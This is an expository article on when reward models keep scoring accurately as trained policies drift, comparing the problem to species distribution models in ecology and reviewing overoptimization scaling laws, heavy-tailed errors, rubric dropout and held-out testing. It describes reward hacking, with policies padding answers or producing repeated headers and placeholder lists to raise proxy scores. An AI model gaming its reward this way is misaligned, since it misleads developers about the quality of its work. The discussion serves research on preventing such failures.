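# Predicting When a Reward Model Will Transfer to New Behavior

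## Reward models, species distribution models and transfer

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to a piece of behavior, most often a written answer to a user's request. Developers train it on judgments from humans or another AI system, then use its scores to train a second model, called the policy, which produces the behavior. This saves labor because people can judge only a small share of the answers a policy writes during training. But training changes the policy's answers, so developers need to predict whether the reward model will still score them accurately when they differ from the answers that were judged.

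Suppose the annotators, whose judgments were used to train the reward model, compared short answers of one or two paragraphs of plain prose. Partway through training, the policy writes answers three times as long, with headings, bullet points and a summary in bold. The reward model scores these answers, as it would any text, but the original judgments don't establish whether the scores still track what the annotators would have preferred.

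An ordinary choice, such as which prompts to train on, can shift a policy's answers in this way. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared policies trained with a reward model on different sets of prompts. On AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended requests, the base model wrote answers of 668 tokens before this training (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training on mathematics prompts shortened the answers to 400 tokens, training on chat prompts lengthened them to 729, and two other prompt sets gave lengths in between, so the choice of prompts made a difference of more than 300 tokens. This doesn't prove that the answers got worse, since one of the paper's quality measures corrects for length and still shows gains.

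Ecologists face a similar problem when they fit a model of where a species lives to records from one region or period, then apply it to another continent or a warmer climate. Both fields use "transfer" to mean applying a fitted model to cases from a different distribution than its training data. A transfer succeeds to the degree that the model stays accurate. Ecologists have spent decades on tests and warning signs for transfer, and their experience may be useful to people who train reward models.

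### From comparisons to a score

Zhao (2026) sets out the standard method in full in *From Approximation to Emergence*. First, an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. This is easier than scoring each answer, because a person may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be sure which of two is more accurate.

To get from picks to scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a score r and that only the difference between two scores affects the choice:

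P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability that an annotator prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(-1.5)), or about 82 percent. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half.

The reward model itself is usually a pretrained language model with a new last layer. That layer turns the network's hidden state, the list of numbers by which it represents the text, into a single score. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of this loss over all pairs:

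loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the annotator chose A and 1.70 if the annotator chose B, so the surprising choice, B, produces the larger correction.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt would not change the fit. A score of 4 therefore does not mean that an answer is good, or that it is better than an answer to another prompt that scored 3. In an example from Zhao, an annotator prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. That choice does not show how much the annotator cared about caution or brevity, or how the same person would compare two long answers. Many such comparisons narrow the possibilities, but only for the kinds of answers they include.

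The policy comes next. Training raises its average score and charges it for moving away from its starting point:

objective = average score − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. For a fixed prompt, the exact optimal policy multiplies the starting policy's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.5, an answer that leads a rival by 1.5 points has its odds against that rival multiplied by e³, about 20. With β at 0.1, the factor is above three million. Practical training only approximates this solution. If the reward model gave the answer its 1.5-point lead by mistake, the formula still raises the answer's odds by the same factor.

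### From field records to a map

A species distribution model uses statistics and the environment at each place to predict where a species can live. *Species Distribution Models* (Elith and Leathwick, 2009) traces the idea to naturalists who noticed that species follow climate and terrain. The model needs records of the species at known locations. Some data sets, such as museum specimens, record only where the species was found, while others also record where surveyors looked and found nothing. The ecologist then looks up environmental variables for each location. According to *Species Distribution Modeling for Machine Learning Practitioners* (2021), the most common source of these variables provides 19 climate variables, averaged over 1970 to 2000, on a grid of about one kilometer.

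The ecologist then fits a function, such as a logistic regression, a collection of decision trees or a neural network, that predicts presence or absence from those variables. The fitted response might rise with summer temperature up to an optimum and then fall. Computing the function for every cell of the grid gives a map of suitable habitat. To project the map to a new region or to the climate of 2080, the ecologist applies the same function to the new region's variables or to a climate model's forecast for that year. As with rewards, the output needs careful interpretation, because it usually represents how suitable the habitat is, not the probability that the species is there.

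Species distribution models can transfer well. Transferred models predicted that the zebra mussel, an invasive shellfish, would establish itself in the Great Lakes region of North America, and they did so five years before anyone found it there. Nobody used the predictions to prevent the invasion, and the region now spends 20 to 100 million dollars a year on the consequences. This example comes from *Outstanding Challenges in the Transferability of Ecological Models* (Yates, Bouchet and colleagues, 2018), the main review of the subject.

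Ecologists distinguish geographic distance from environmental distance. A valley floor and the ridge above it are close together but have very different environments, while sites on different continents can share a climate. A model fitted only to environmental variables ignores where the sites are. Yates and colleagues plotted 20 published transfers over distances from tens to thousands of kilometers. The original researchers had judged nine of them successful, six mixed and five poor. Success depended on how much the environments differed and had little to do with distance in kilometers. The 20 cases were illustrations, so nine in 20 is not a success rate.

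The number of training steps since the annotators finished is like distance in kilometers for a species distribution model. It is easy to count but may be only loosely related to how much the policy's answers have changed.

Not every transfer requires extrapolation. If the survey already covered all the conditions in the new region, the model only interpolates, as Qiao (2018) points out in a test of 11 modeling algorithms on simulated species. Elith and Leathwick consider interpolation reliable enough for most decisions if the data and model are reasonable and the correlations between variables stay stable. They call extrapolation "inherently risky", because no record of the species directly supports the prediction. By the same reasoning, a reward model extrapolates little when it scores a new policy whose answers resemble those it was trained on.

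The parts of the two problems line up as follows.

| Part of the problem | Species distribution model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A single case | A place at a given time | An answer to a prompt |
| Features of the case | Environment: temperature, rainfall, soil | Behavior: length, format, tone, the hidden state |
| Source of the training data | Survey region | Training responses |
| What the observer records | Species response: present or absent | Human judgment: which answer is better |
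| What the model puts out | Suitability of the habitat | Score of the answer |
| New conditions | Future climate or new region | New policy |

### Changed inputs and changed relations

Transfer can fail because the inputs change or because the right answer for a given input changes. These two kinds of failure call for different checks.

Statisticians call a change in the inputs alone covariate shift. The new cases have different features, but the right answer for any given features stays the same. Zhao describes the drift of a policy toward new lengths, styles and formats as "the alignment analogue of covariate shift". *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses test sets that come close to pure covariate shift. A language model paraphrased all the answers from an ordinary test set, or translated them into French or Spanish. The wording changes completely, but the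 better answer of each pair should remain the better one. Any loss of accuracy then comes from the reward model's handling of unfamiliar text.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that reward model accuracy is highly sensitive to changes in the answers. It cites an experiment in which a reward model ranked 72.3 percent of pairs correctly, and so more than a quarter incorrectly, even when both prompts and answers came from the familiar distribution. It also cites work on implicit reward models, which derive their scores from a language model's own probabilities. These models lost up to 7 percent of accuracy when a different policy wrote the answers.

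Robotics researchers describe the same failure in stronger terms. *GIFT* (2026) says a learned reward may assign "arbitrary or misleading values" to situations outside its training data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a related result for learning methods that cannot distinguish between rewards with the same average in training. For these methods, training in one environment leaves the reward essentially unconstrained wherever a second environment responds differently to the same action. For example, a robot pushes doors in a training building where half of them open, and the training data fix only the average reward for pushing, say 1 point. A reward of 1 point for either outcome fits those data, and so does a reward of 11 points for an open door and −9 for a closed one. In a second building where nine doors in ten open, the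 average for pushing is still 1 under the first reward but 9 under the second. Other rewards that fit the training data could give any average in the second building.

The theorem applies more to robots and games than to chatbots, because within a single written answer, once a token is chosen, adding it to the text involves no chance. A simpler point in the same paper does apply to chatbots. If the situations reachable in the two settings differ greatly, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its built-in preference for some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

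Machine-learning researchers call a change in the relation between the inputs and the right answer concept shift, and ecologists call it non-stationarity. Rollinson, Finley and colleagues (2021), in *Working across space and time*, stress that a wide range of conditions is not itself a problem. Data from cold and warm places help a model, as long as temperature affects abundance in the same way everywhere. But when a local population has adapted and responds to temperature differently, the model makes wrong predictions even at temperatures that its training data covered thoroughly.

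Human judgment can be non-stationary because new annotators may have different standards, or because the facts change, so that an answer about tax law that was right last year may be wrong now. A less obvious kind of non-stationarity arises when a feature predicts judgments only because it is correlated with something else. In ecology, elevation rarely affects a plant directly, but it matters because temperature and rainfall vary with it. Elith and Leathwick warn that extrapolation from such indirect variables is especially prone to error, since their relationship to the direct variables differs from place to place and over time. Length can be an indirect variable for a reward model. Annotators may prefer detailed answers because terse ones leave out important qualifications, so length predicts their choices. A policy can then lengthen its answers with padding instead of qualifications, and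 length alone doesn't distinguish the two.

How much non-stationarity there is therefore depends on the features used to describe the answers. If length is the only feature, its relation to quality has changed. But if the features also include the number of useful qualifications, their relation to quality may have stayed the same while long answers with few qualifications became more common. Rollinson and colleagues similarly interpret apparent non-stationarity as a sign that other factors or processes are at work. This distinction helps little when nobody has measured the missing variable, which is often the case.

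A novelty measure can warn of covariate shift but not of a change in the right answers, because it uses only the inputs to calculate how far a new case lies from the training cases. In a made-up example, every training pair contains one answer with headings and one without, and the answer with headings is better 90 percent of the time. The new policy's pairs are split the same way, but the answer with headings is better only 30 percent of the time. A reward model that relies entirely on headings drops from 90 percent accuracy to 30 percent, while a novelty measure based on headings registers no change. Yates and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in ecology's tools, which can map where conditions are new but cannot predict how a species will respond there. Finding that out requires new observations or, for a reward model, new judgments.

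### What ecology has to lend

The 2018 review also gives reason to keep expectations modest, because ecology had no widely applicable set of metrics for transferability. Studies used different measures of accuracy on different species, and Yates and colleagues concluded that comparisons between studies would mean little until that changed. The review's 50 experts used a modified Delphi process, a structured method for collecting and ranking expert opinion, to list twelve open problems, six fundamental and six technical. They gave the highest priority to the question "How should transferability be assessed?"

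Transferability is hard to judge partly because people most want transferred predictions where data are scarce, and scarce data make those predictions hard to check. The accuracy a map needs also depends on how much harm its errors would do, which can't be determined statistically. Anyone who borrows from ecology will find particular tests and distance measures, each with its own record of success and failure, but as of 2018 the field had no agreed measure of transferability.

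The comparison also calls for caution because no published study seems to have connected ecology's work on transfer with reward models. It is an argument by analogy, and the analogy is visibly imperfect. Ecologists have tested their methods on species and machine-learning researchers have tested related ideas on reward models, but evidence from one field does not automatically apply to the other.

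A species distribution model usually has no information about a bird beyond the records and variables that the ecologist supplied. A reward model starts from a language model already trained on an enormous amount of text, including many long documents with headings and bullet points. An answer can therefore be unlike those in the human comparisons but still resemble the pretraining text. This should help, and it may let reward models transfer better than ecology's experience would suggest, although a model can represent a format well and still mispredict what people think of it. Pretraining also makes it less clear whether to measure an answer's novelty against the pretraining text or the comparisons, which are very different collections.

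The features also differ. An ecologist chooses a few dozen variables at most, each with a name and a unit, and can drop elevation in favor of temperature on biological grounds. A reward model learns thousands of features in training. Llama-3.1-8B, a common starting point, represents a text by 4,096 numbers at each layer. Few of those numbers have an agreed meaning, so nobody can identify and remove the ones that merely stand in for quality. With so many features, almost any new answer will be unusual in some respect, and a simple range check could flag everything. Such a check could also miss a new property of an answer, because a property that the network does not represent cannot show up as novel in its hidden state.

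The last difference, that training pushes a policy toward whatever the reward model scores highly, probably matters most. The climate changes for physical reasons, which don't depend on where a species distribution model overestimates habitat. Because training selects the policy's new answers by score, they are not a random sample of unfamiliar behavior. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Developers do have one advantage over ecologists, since they can sample the current policy now and pay people to judge its answers, while ecologists cannot survey where species will live in 2080.

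## What happens when a policy is optimized against a reward model

Optimizing a policy against a reward model usually improves the policy's answers at first. With more optimization, the proxy reward (the score that the reward model gives) keeps rising, while the true reward (the quality that the score should track) may level off or fall. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) use the term "hacking threshold" for the point beyond which the true reward falls while the proxy reward still rises. A developer would like to know in advance where this point is.

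Not every reward model has such a threshold. Khalaf and colleagues list four ways the true reward can change as optimization gets stronger: it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline from the start. Which one happens depends on which answers the reward model gets wrong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest harmless case, a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. The ranking is still perfect, so choosing the highest-scored answer does no damage.

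### Why selection magnifies errors

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. An answer is more likely to be kept if its score is too high, so the kept answer's score tends to overstate its quality. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

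Suppose that the quality of a policy's answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the reward model adds an independent normal error with the same mean and standard deviation. The reward model then ranks 75 percent of random pairs correctly. The highest-scoring of 100 answers will have an average score of about 3.5, half from quality and half from error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that when quality and error are independent and normal, the top answer's score above the mean divides between them in proportion to their variances. In the example, quality still rises as more answers are sampled, but half as fast as the score.

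A decline requires a different kind of error. Suppose a second reward model ranks 99 percent of answers perfectly, and their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The other 1 percent, perhaps answers that cite invented sources, have a quality of 0 but get the highest scores. This reward model ranks 98 percent of random pairs correctly, far more than the first one. But best-of-n returns one of these bad answers whenever the n draws include one.

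| Answers drawn (n) | Chance that a bad answer wins | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |

Answer quality peaks at about ten draws, and at 100 draws the selected answer is worse than a random one. Quality declines with the reward model that has 98 percent accuracy but never with the one that has 75 percent accuracy.

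Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, work with an exact formula for this. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at quantile u of the score, so that Q(0.99) describes answers that outscore 99 percent of the others. The true reward under best-of-n is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

The weight n·u^(n−1) moves toward u = 1 as n grows. At n = 64, nearly half of it lies above the 99th percentile, a region that contributes almost nothing to a reward model's average accuracy. Gui and colleagues also prove that V(n) never has more turning points than Q(u), so the true reward can decline only if answers near the top of the ranking are worse than some ranked below them.

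### The optimum under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty also favors high scores, but it spreads the probability over many answers. In symbols, the previous section's optimal policy for a prompt x is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the starting policy, r(x, y) is the score of answer y, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the starting policy as a prior belief and the exponentiated reward as the evidence that updates it. To check that π* is the optimum, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

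β ln Z(x) − β KL(π, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy π. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best choice is π = π*.

As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the answer with the highest score, even if that score is a mistake.

The formula also gives a reason to measure the amount of optimization by the square root of the KL divergence, which researchers often write as d. If scores under the starting policy are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy raises their mean by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). The gain in proxy reward is then σ·√(2·KL), which is linear in d.

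### Measuring the peak

Before 2022, researchers had often seen the true reward fall under heavy optimization, but finding where it peaks takes many human judgments. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000 pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once by best-of-n and once by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model. To make scores comparable, they set the starting policy's average score to 0 and the variance of the gold scores to 1.

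With both methods the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and settled on these two:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted to each curve, and this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, α is the gain per unit of distance and β is how fast that gain shrinks. The second formula fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

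Each peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β·exp(α/β − 1).

For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, where it is one standard deviation above its starting level. The standard formula, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n, converts this to about 148 samples. The gold score returns to its starting level only at d = 4, or about 24 million samples. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, a KL divergence of 7.4.

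*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the conversion gives only an upper bound on the KL divergence. The bound is close to the true value when every possible answer is improbable, as with long texts. But when only two answers are possible and they are equally likely, the true KL divergence never exceeds 0.69, however large n becomes.

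A given KL divergence also doesn't mean the same thing for reinforcement learning as it does for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n before reaching its peak. A policy can change in ways that increase the KL divergence without affecting the reward. We therefore can't use a safe distance for one method to infer a safe distance for the other.

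The best-of-n formula passed one test on new data. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (a KL divergence of about 10). The formula predicted the new gold scores well, but they found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of "A sponge". Few people would rank those two answers that way, so the gold model is itself an imperfect stand-in for human judgment.

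Gao and colleagues connect α with ordinary noise, which makes the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy but cannot make it fall. They expect that β mostly reflects answers outside the proxy's training distribution, where the relation between score and quality weakens. If so, the decline is a failure of transfer, and β measures how quickly it sets in. They didn't test this directly, since they didn't measure how unfamiliar the answers were.

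### How the peak depends on size and data

In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, at least roughly. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. A larger proxy therefore allowed more optimization before the gold score peaked, and the peak was higher. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

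Varying the amount of data gave less regular results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but α and β followed no clean trend. Training once on four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same data did not improve it.

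Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for the missing law with larger models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The highest gold score that a proxy reached grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40 percent. With noise-free labels, the formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the peaks. When simulated noise reversed about a third of the labels, it still explained about 95 percent.

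The theory behind this result treats optimization as a choice among many answers of normally distributed quality. The achievable gain is at most σ·√(2·min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is the standard deviation of quality, p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt, and M is the number of comparisons. Raising the KL divergence well above ln(pM) therefore brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. With ten times as many comparisons, the KL divergence can usefully be about 2.3 higher. The exact form of the law is less certain than the fit suggests, because plain ln M did about as well as its square root for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or with a trained policy.

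Developers can also spread their data collection over time, retraining the reward model on answers from the current policy. If α and β stay the same in each round and the distances add up, the formula of Gao and colleagues implies that k rounds raise the final gold score by β·d·ln k. They derived this result but did not test it. It must fail at some point, because otherwise using more and shorter rounds would raise the score without limit.

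### When a KL limit protects

Developers often limit a policy's KL divergence from its starting point, assuming that a policy that stays close cannot exploit the reward model's errors very far. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether this assumption holds depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that e^(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. The normal distribution is light-tailed.

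If the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average proxy reward at a KL divergence as close to zero as you like, with no gain in true reward. It does this by leaving almost all of the starting policy's answers unchanged and putting a little probability on answers with enormous errors. Suppose that under the starting policy an error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy that raises the share of answers with errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred increases the average proxy reward by at least 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. A policy that raises the share with errors above a million to one in 100,000 also gains at least 10, at a KL divergence of 0.0003. If the errors were standard normal, raising the share above 1,000 to one in a hundred would require a KL divergence of about 5,000. Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed case catastrophic Goodhart,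 after the adage that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

A KL limit works if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Loosening the limit then raises the true reward, and raises it indefinitely if quality has no upper bound. Both conditions matter. Suppose the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but scores middling ones with a large, normally distributed error that averages zero. These errors are light-tailed and unbiased, but they depend on quality. The highest scores go to middling answers with large positive errors, so strong enough selection favors those answers over the best ones.

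Gui and colleagues work out the corresponding cases for best-of-n when the true reward has an upper bound and the errors are independent of it. As n grows, the true reward keeps rising toward the best possible value if the errors are normal. It levels off if they have an exponential tail, and with heavier tails it eventually returns to the level of a random answer. If the errors depend on the true reward and are largest on bad answers, the true reward can fall below that of a random answer even when the errors are normal.

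Best-of-n is somewhat safer than training when tails are heavy, because it can only return one of the n answers it sampled. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of rewards that includes heavy-tailed ones, the reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of ln n. Best-of-n does not produce the severe failure that Kwa and colleagues describe for these rewards.

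Measurements so far suggest light tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, and the scores looked approximately normal. The scores of random strings of tokens were harder to classify. A targeted search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting. If a policy used the best string for 1 percent of its answers, it would gain less than 0.03 points at a KL divergence above 13. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) found that a normal curve described the upper tail of another reward model's scores on mathematics problems. All of these results concern scores, and light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence that the errors are light-tailed too.

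If tails are light, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depended on quality, because policies optimized for high error may write answers with features that people dislike. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, may have had heavier tails than the open ones. The first explanation seems more likely because it fits the idea that the worst errors occur on unfamiliar answers, and it doesn't require one company's reward models to be unusual.

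Declines are also less common than Gao's curves might suggest. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. The top-scored answers were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all in programming. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, peaked at two samples and had lost 6 percentage points of correctness by 32. Three others reduced correctness from the second sample on, and the largest loss was 17 points. But 32 samples correspond to a KL divergence of at most 2.5, so these results are weak evidence about training runs that go much further.

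### The same pattern with rubrics

As of 2026, some developers replace the learned reward model with a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Overoptimization occurs with rubrics too. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on medical and science rubrics, with the inexpensive GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they also tested the policy on prompts from other benchmarks and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same answers to provide the gold score.

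On the medical test, both scores rose together at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44. On the science test, the gold score fell further, from 67.5 percent near step 200 to about 46 percent at step 600. By then the answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the maximum length. A judge that was too generous by a fixed amount could not produce these curves, because a fixed bias would not make the gold score fall.

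Yang and colleagues tried a simple remedy. At each training step they removed a random part of each rubric, so that no single criterion earned a reward every time. They compared the peak gold score with the average over steps 400 to 600, in percent:

| Criteria removed | Medical, peak | Medical, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
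| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Removing criteria hardly changed the peak scores, so the benefit came from a slower decline afterward. In the science runs, the gold score still fell 16 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points with none removed. On the medical test, removing 60 percent of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. Removing similarly worded criteria as a group worked better than removing each one independently, since a near-duplicate left in place could keep rewarding the same shortcut.

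The science gains are more convincing than the medical ones. Yang and colleagues trained nearly every setting only once. They trained just one setting twice, a smaller model of 4 billion parameters on the medical task with half the criteria removed. One run averaged 26.2 percent and the other 23.1, against 23.2 without dropout. The 3-point difference between these two runs is as large as any of the medical gains. Yang and colleagues also plot scores against training steps instead of KL divergence, so their results confirm the rise and fall for a newer kind of proxy but do not test the formulas of Gao and colleagues.

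### Estimating the coefficients for a new setting

A developer needs α and β to predict a peak with these formulas, and nobody can yet calculate them from a description of the reward model and its data. Gao and colleagues estimated them by fitting the formulas to curves they had already measured, for one family of models and one set of prompts. Aouad and colleagues also fitted two constants to each of their curves. A new reward model, policy or optimization method needs its own estimates, which require true-reward judgments of answers at several distances from the starting policy.

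Small errors in the estimates of α and β can move the predicted peak a long way. In the best-of-n example, α = 1 and β = 0.25 put the peak at 148 samples. If β is really 0.20, the peak is at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples. Early measurements barely distinguish the two cases. At a KL divergence of 1, or about six samples, the predicted gold score is 0.75 in the first case and 0.80 in the second. Even with α known exactly, it would take roughly 1,600 scored answers to make that difference twice the standard error. Judgments from further along the curve distinguish the cases much better, but collecting them requires optimizing the policy further before knowing where the peak is.

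The curve can also change shape beyond the last measurement. Gui and colleagues prove that two reward models can look the same on any finite set of answers and still diverge at larger n, because a flaw confined to one answer in 10,000 has little effect until n is in the thousands. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warn that the fitted laws may not hold for policies that can.

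## Testing a reward model on held-out behavior

Testing a reward model means comparing its scores with human judgments, or with checkable results, on answers left out of its training. The test predicts how well the reward model will train a policy only if the test conditions resemble those of policy training. A developer therefore has to choose a suitable measure of success, and then which answers to hold out.

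### Choosing a measure of success

The most common measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Calibration measures how closely predicted preferences match observed ones. If the scores imply an 80 percent chance that annotators prefer an answer, annotators should prefer it about 80 percent of the time. Other tests cover only the top of the ranking, such as how often the highest-scoring of 32 answers is correct. The quality of the policy trained with the reward model matters most, but measuring it takes a full training run.

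These measures can disagree about which of two reward models is better. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write any of ten answers to a prompt, with qualities from 1 to 10. One reward model ranks them correctly, except that it puts the worst answer on top. Another puts the best answer on top and ranks the other nine at random.

| Measure | Worst answer on top, rest in order | Best answer on top, rest at random |
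|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 36 of 45 (80%) | 27 of 45 on average (60%) |
| Quality of the top-scored answer | 1 | 10 |
| Gain in average quality from light training | 3.75/β | 2.25/β |

The less accurate reward model is better for picking one of the ten answers, but the more accurate one is better for light training with a KL penalty. The last row scores each answer by its rank, with 10 for the top answer. When the penalty's weight, β, is large, average quality rises by about the covariance of score and quality, divided by β. As β shrinks, the policy trained with the more accurate reward model ends up writing the worst answer every time.

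A reward model's calibration can change while its ranking of answers stays the same. Doubling all its scores doesn't affect its accuracy or its best-of-n choices. But a 1.5-point lead, which implies that 82 percent of annotators prefer the higher-scoring answer, becomes a 3-point lead, which implies 95 percent. In training, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the KL penalty coefficient β, so a developer who keeps the old β gets a policy further from its starting point than intended.

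Real reward models can also perform equally well in a best-of-n test but differ when used to train a policy. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared several 3-billion-parameter proxy reward models against a 13-billion-parameter gold model. Three of the proxies, including an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, did about equally well with best-of-n. When the same three were used to train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the gold score soon fell for two of them.

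### Low error and high regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low expected error on the test data does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the true reward that a developer loses by optimizing the learned reward instead of the true one. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem as a reason for concern about how developers evaluate reward models.

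A reward model with low test error can still produce a bad policy because the answers it overrates can be rare, as with the 98 percent accurate model that ruined best-of-n. Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 1, and that a reward model scores every answer correctly except a worthless one, which it scores slightly above 1. If that answer makes up a share p of the test data, the model's expected error is about p. But the policy that maximizes the model's score always gives that answer, so its regret is 1, the largest possible, however small p is.

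If every possible answer has a probability of at least p in the test data, an expected error of ε guarantees an error of at most ε/p on any single answer and a regret of at most 2ε/p. This guarantee is useless in practice for text because p is too small. A 100-token answer has a probability of about 10^(−30) if each token has a probability of one half.

A KL penalty helps only if it is strong. The closed-form optimal policy gives no answer more than e^(R/β) times its probability under the starting policy, where R is the range of the scores and β is the strength of the penalty. The expected error on the trained policy's answers is therefore at most e^(R/β) times the expected error on the starting policy's answers. With R = 1 and β = 1, this factor is 2.7, so a good test result on the starting policy's answers is still informative after training. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so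 an expected error of 0.001 before training gives a bound of about 22, which is useless because it exceeds the entire range of the scores.

These are worst cases, and a real reward model may do much better. But they show that the choice of test answers matters as much as the error measured on them.

### Why random splits flatter a model

Cross-validation divides the data into parts, called folds, trains a model on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until every fold has been the test set. Most people assign cases to folds at random. In ecology, a randomly chosen test plot usually has neighbors in the training data with nearly the same climate, soil and history. A flexible model can predict the test plot well by learning the peculiarities of that neighborhood, but this doesn't help it predict plots in a region with no training plots nearby.

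Preference data also contain closely related examples. If annotators compare all pairs among four answers to a prompt, they make six comparisons. When a developer independently holds out each comparison with a probability of 10 percent, the chance that a held-out comparison's other five are also held out is one in 100,000. The training data therefore almost always include the held-out comparison's prompt, and usually both of its answers.

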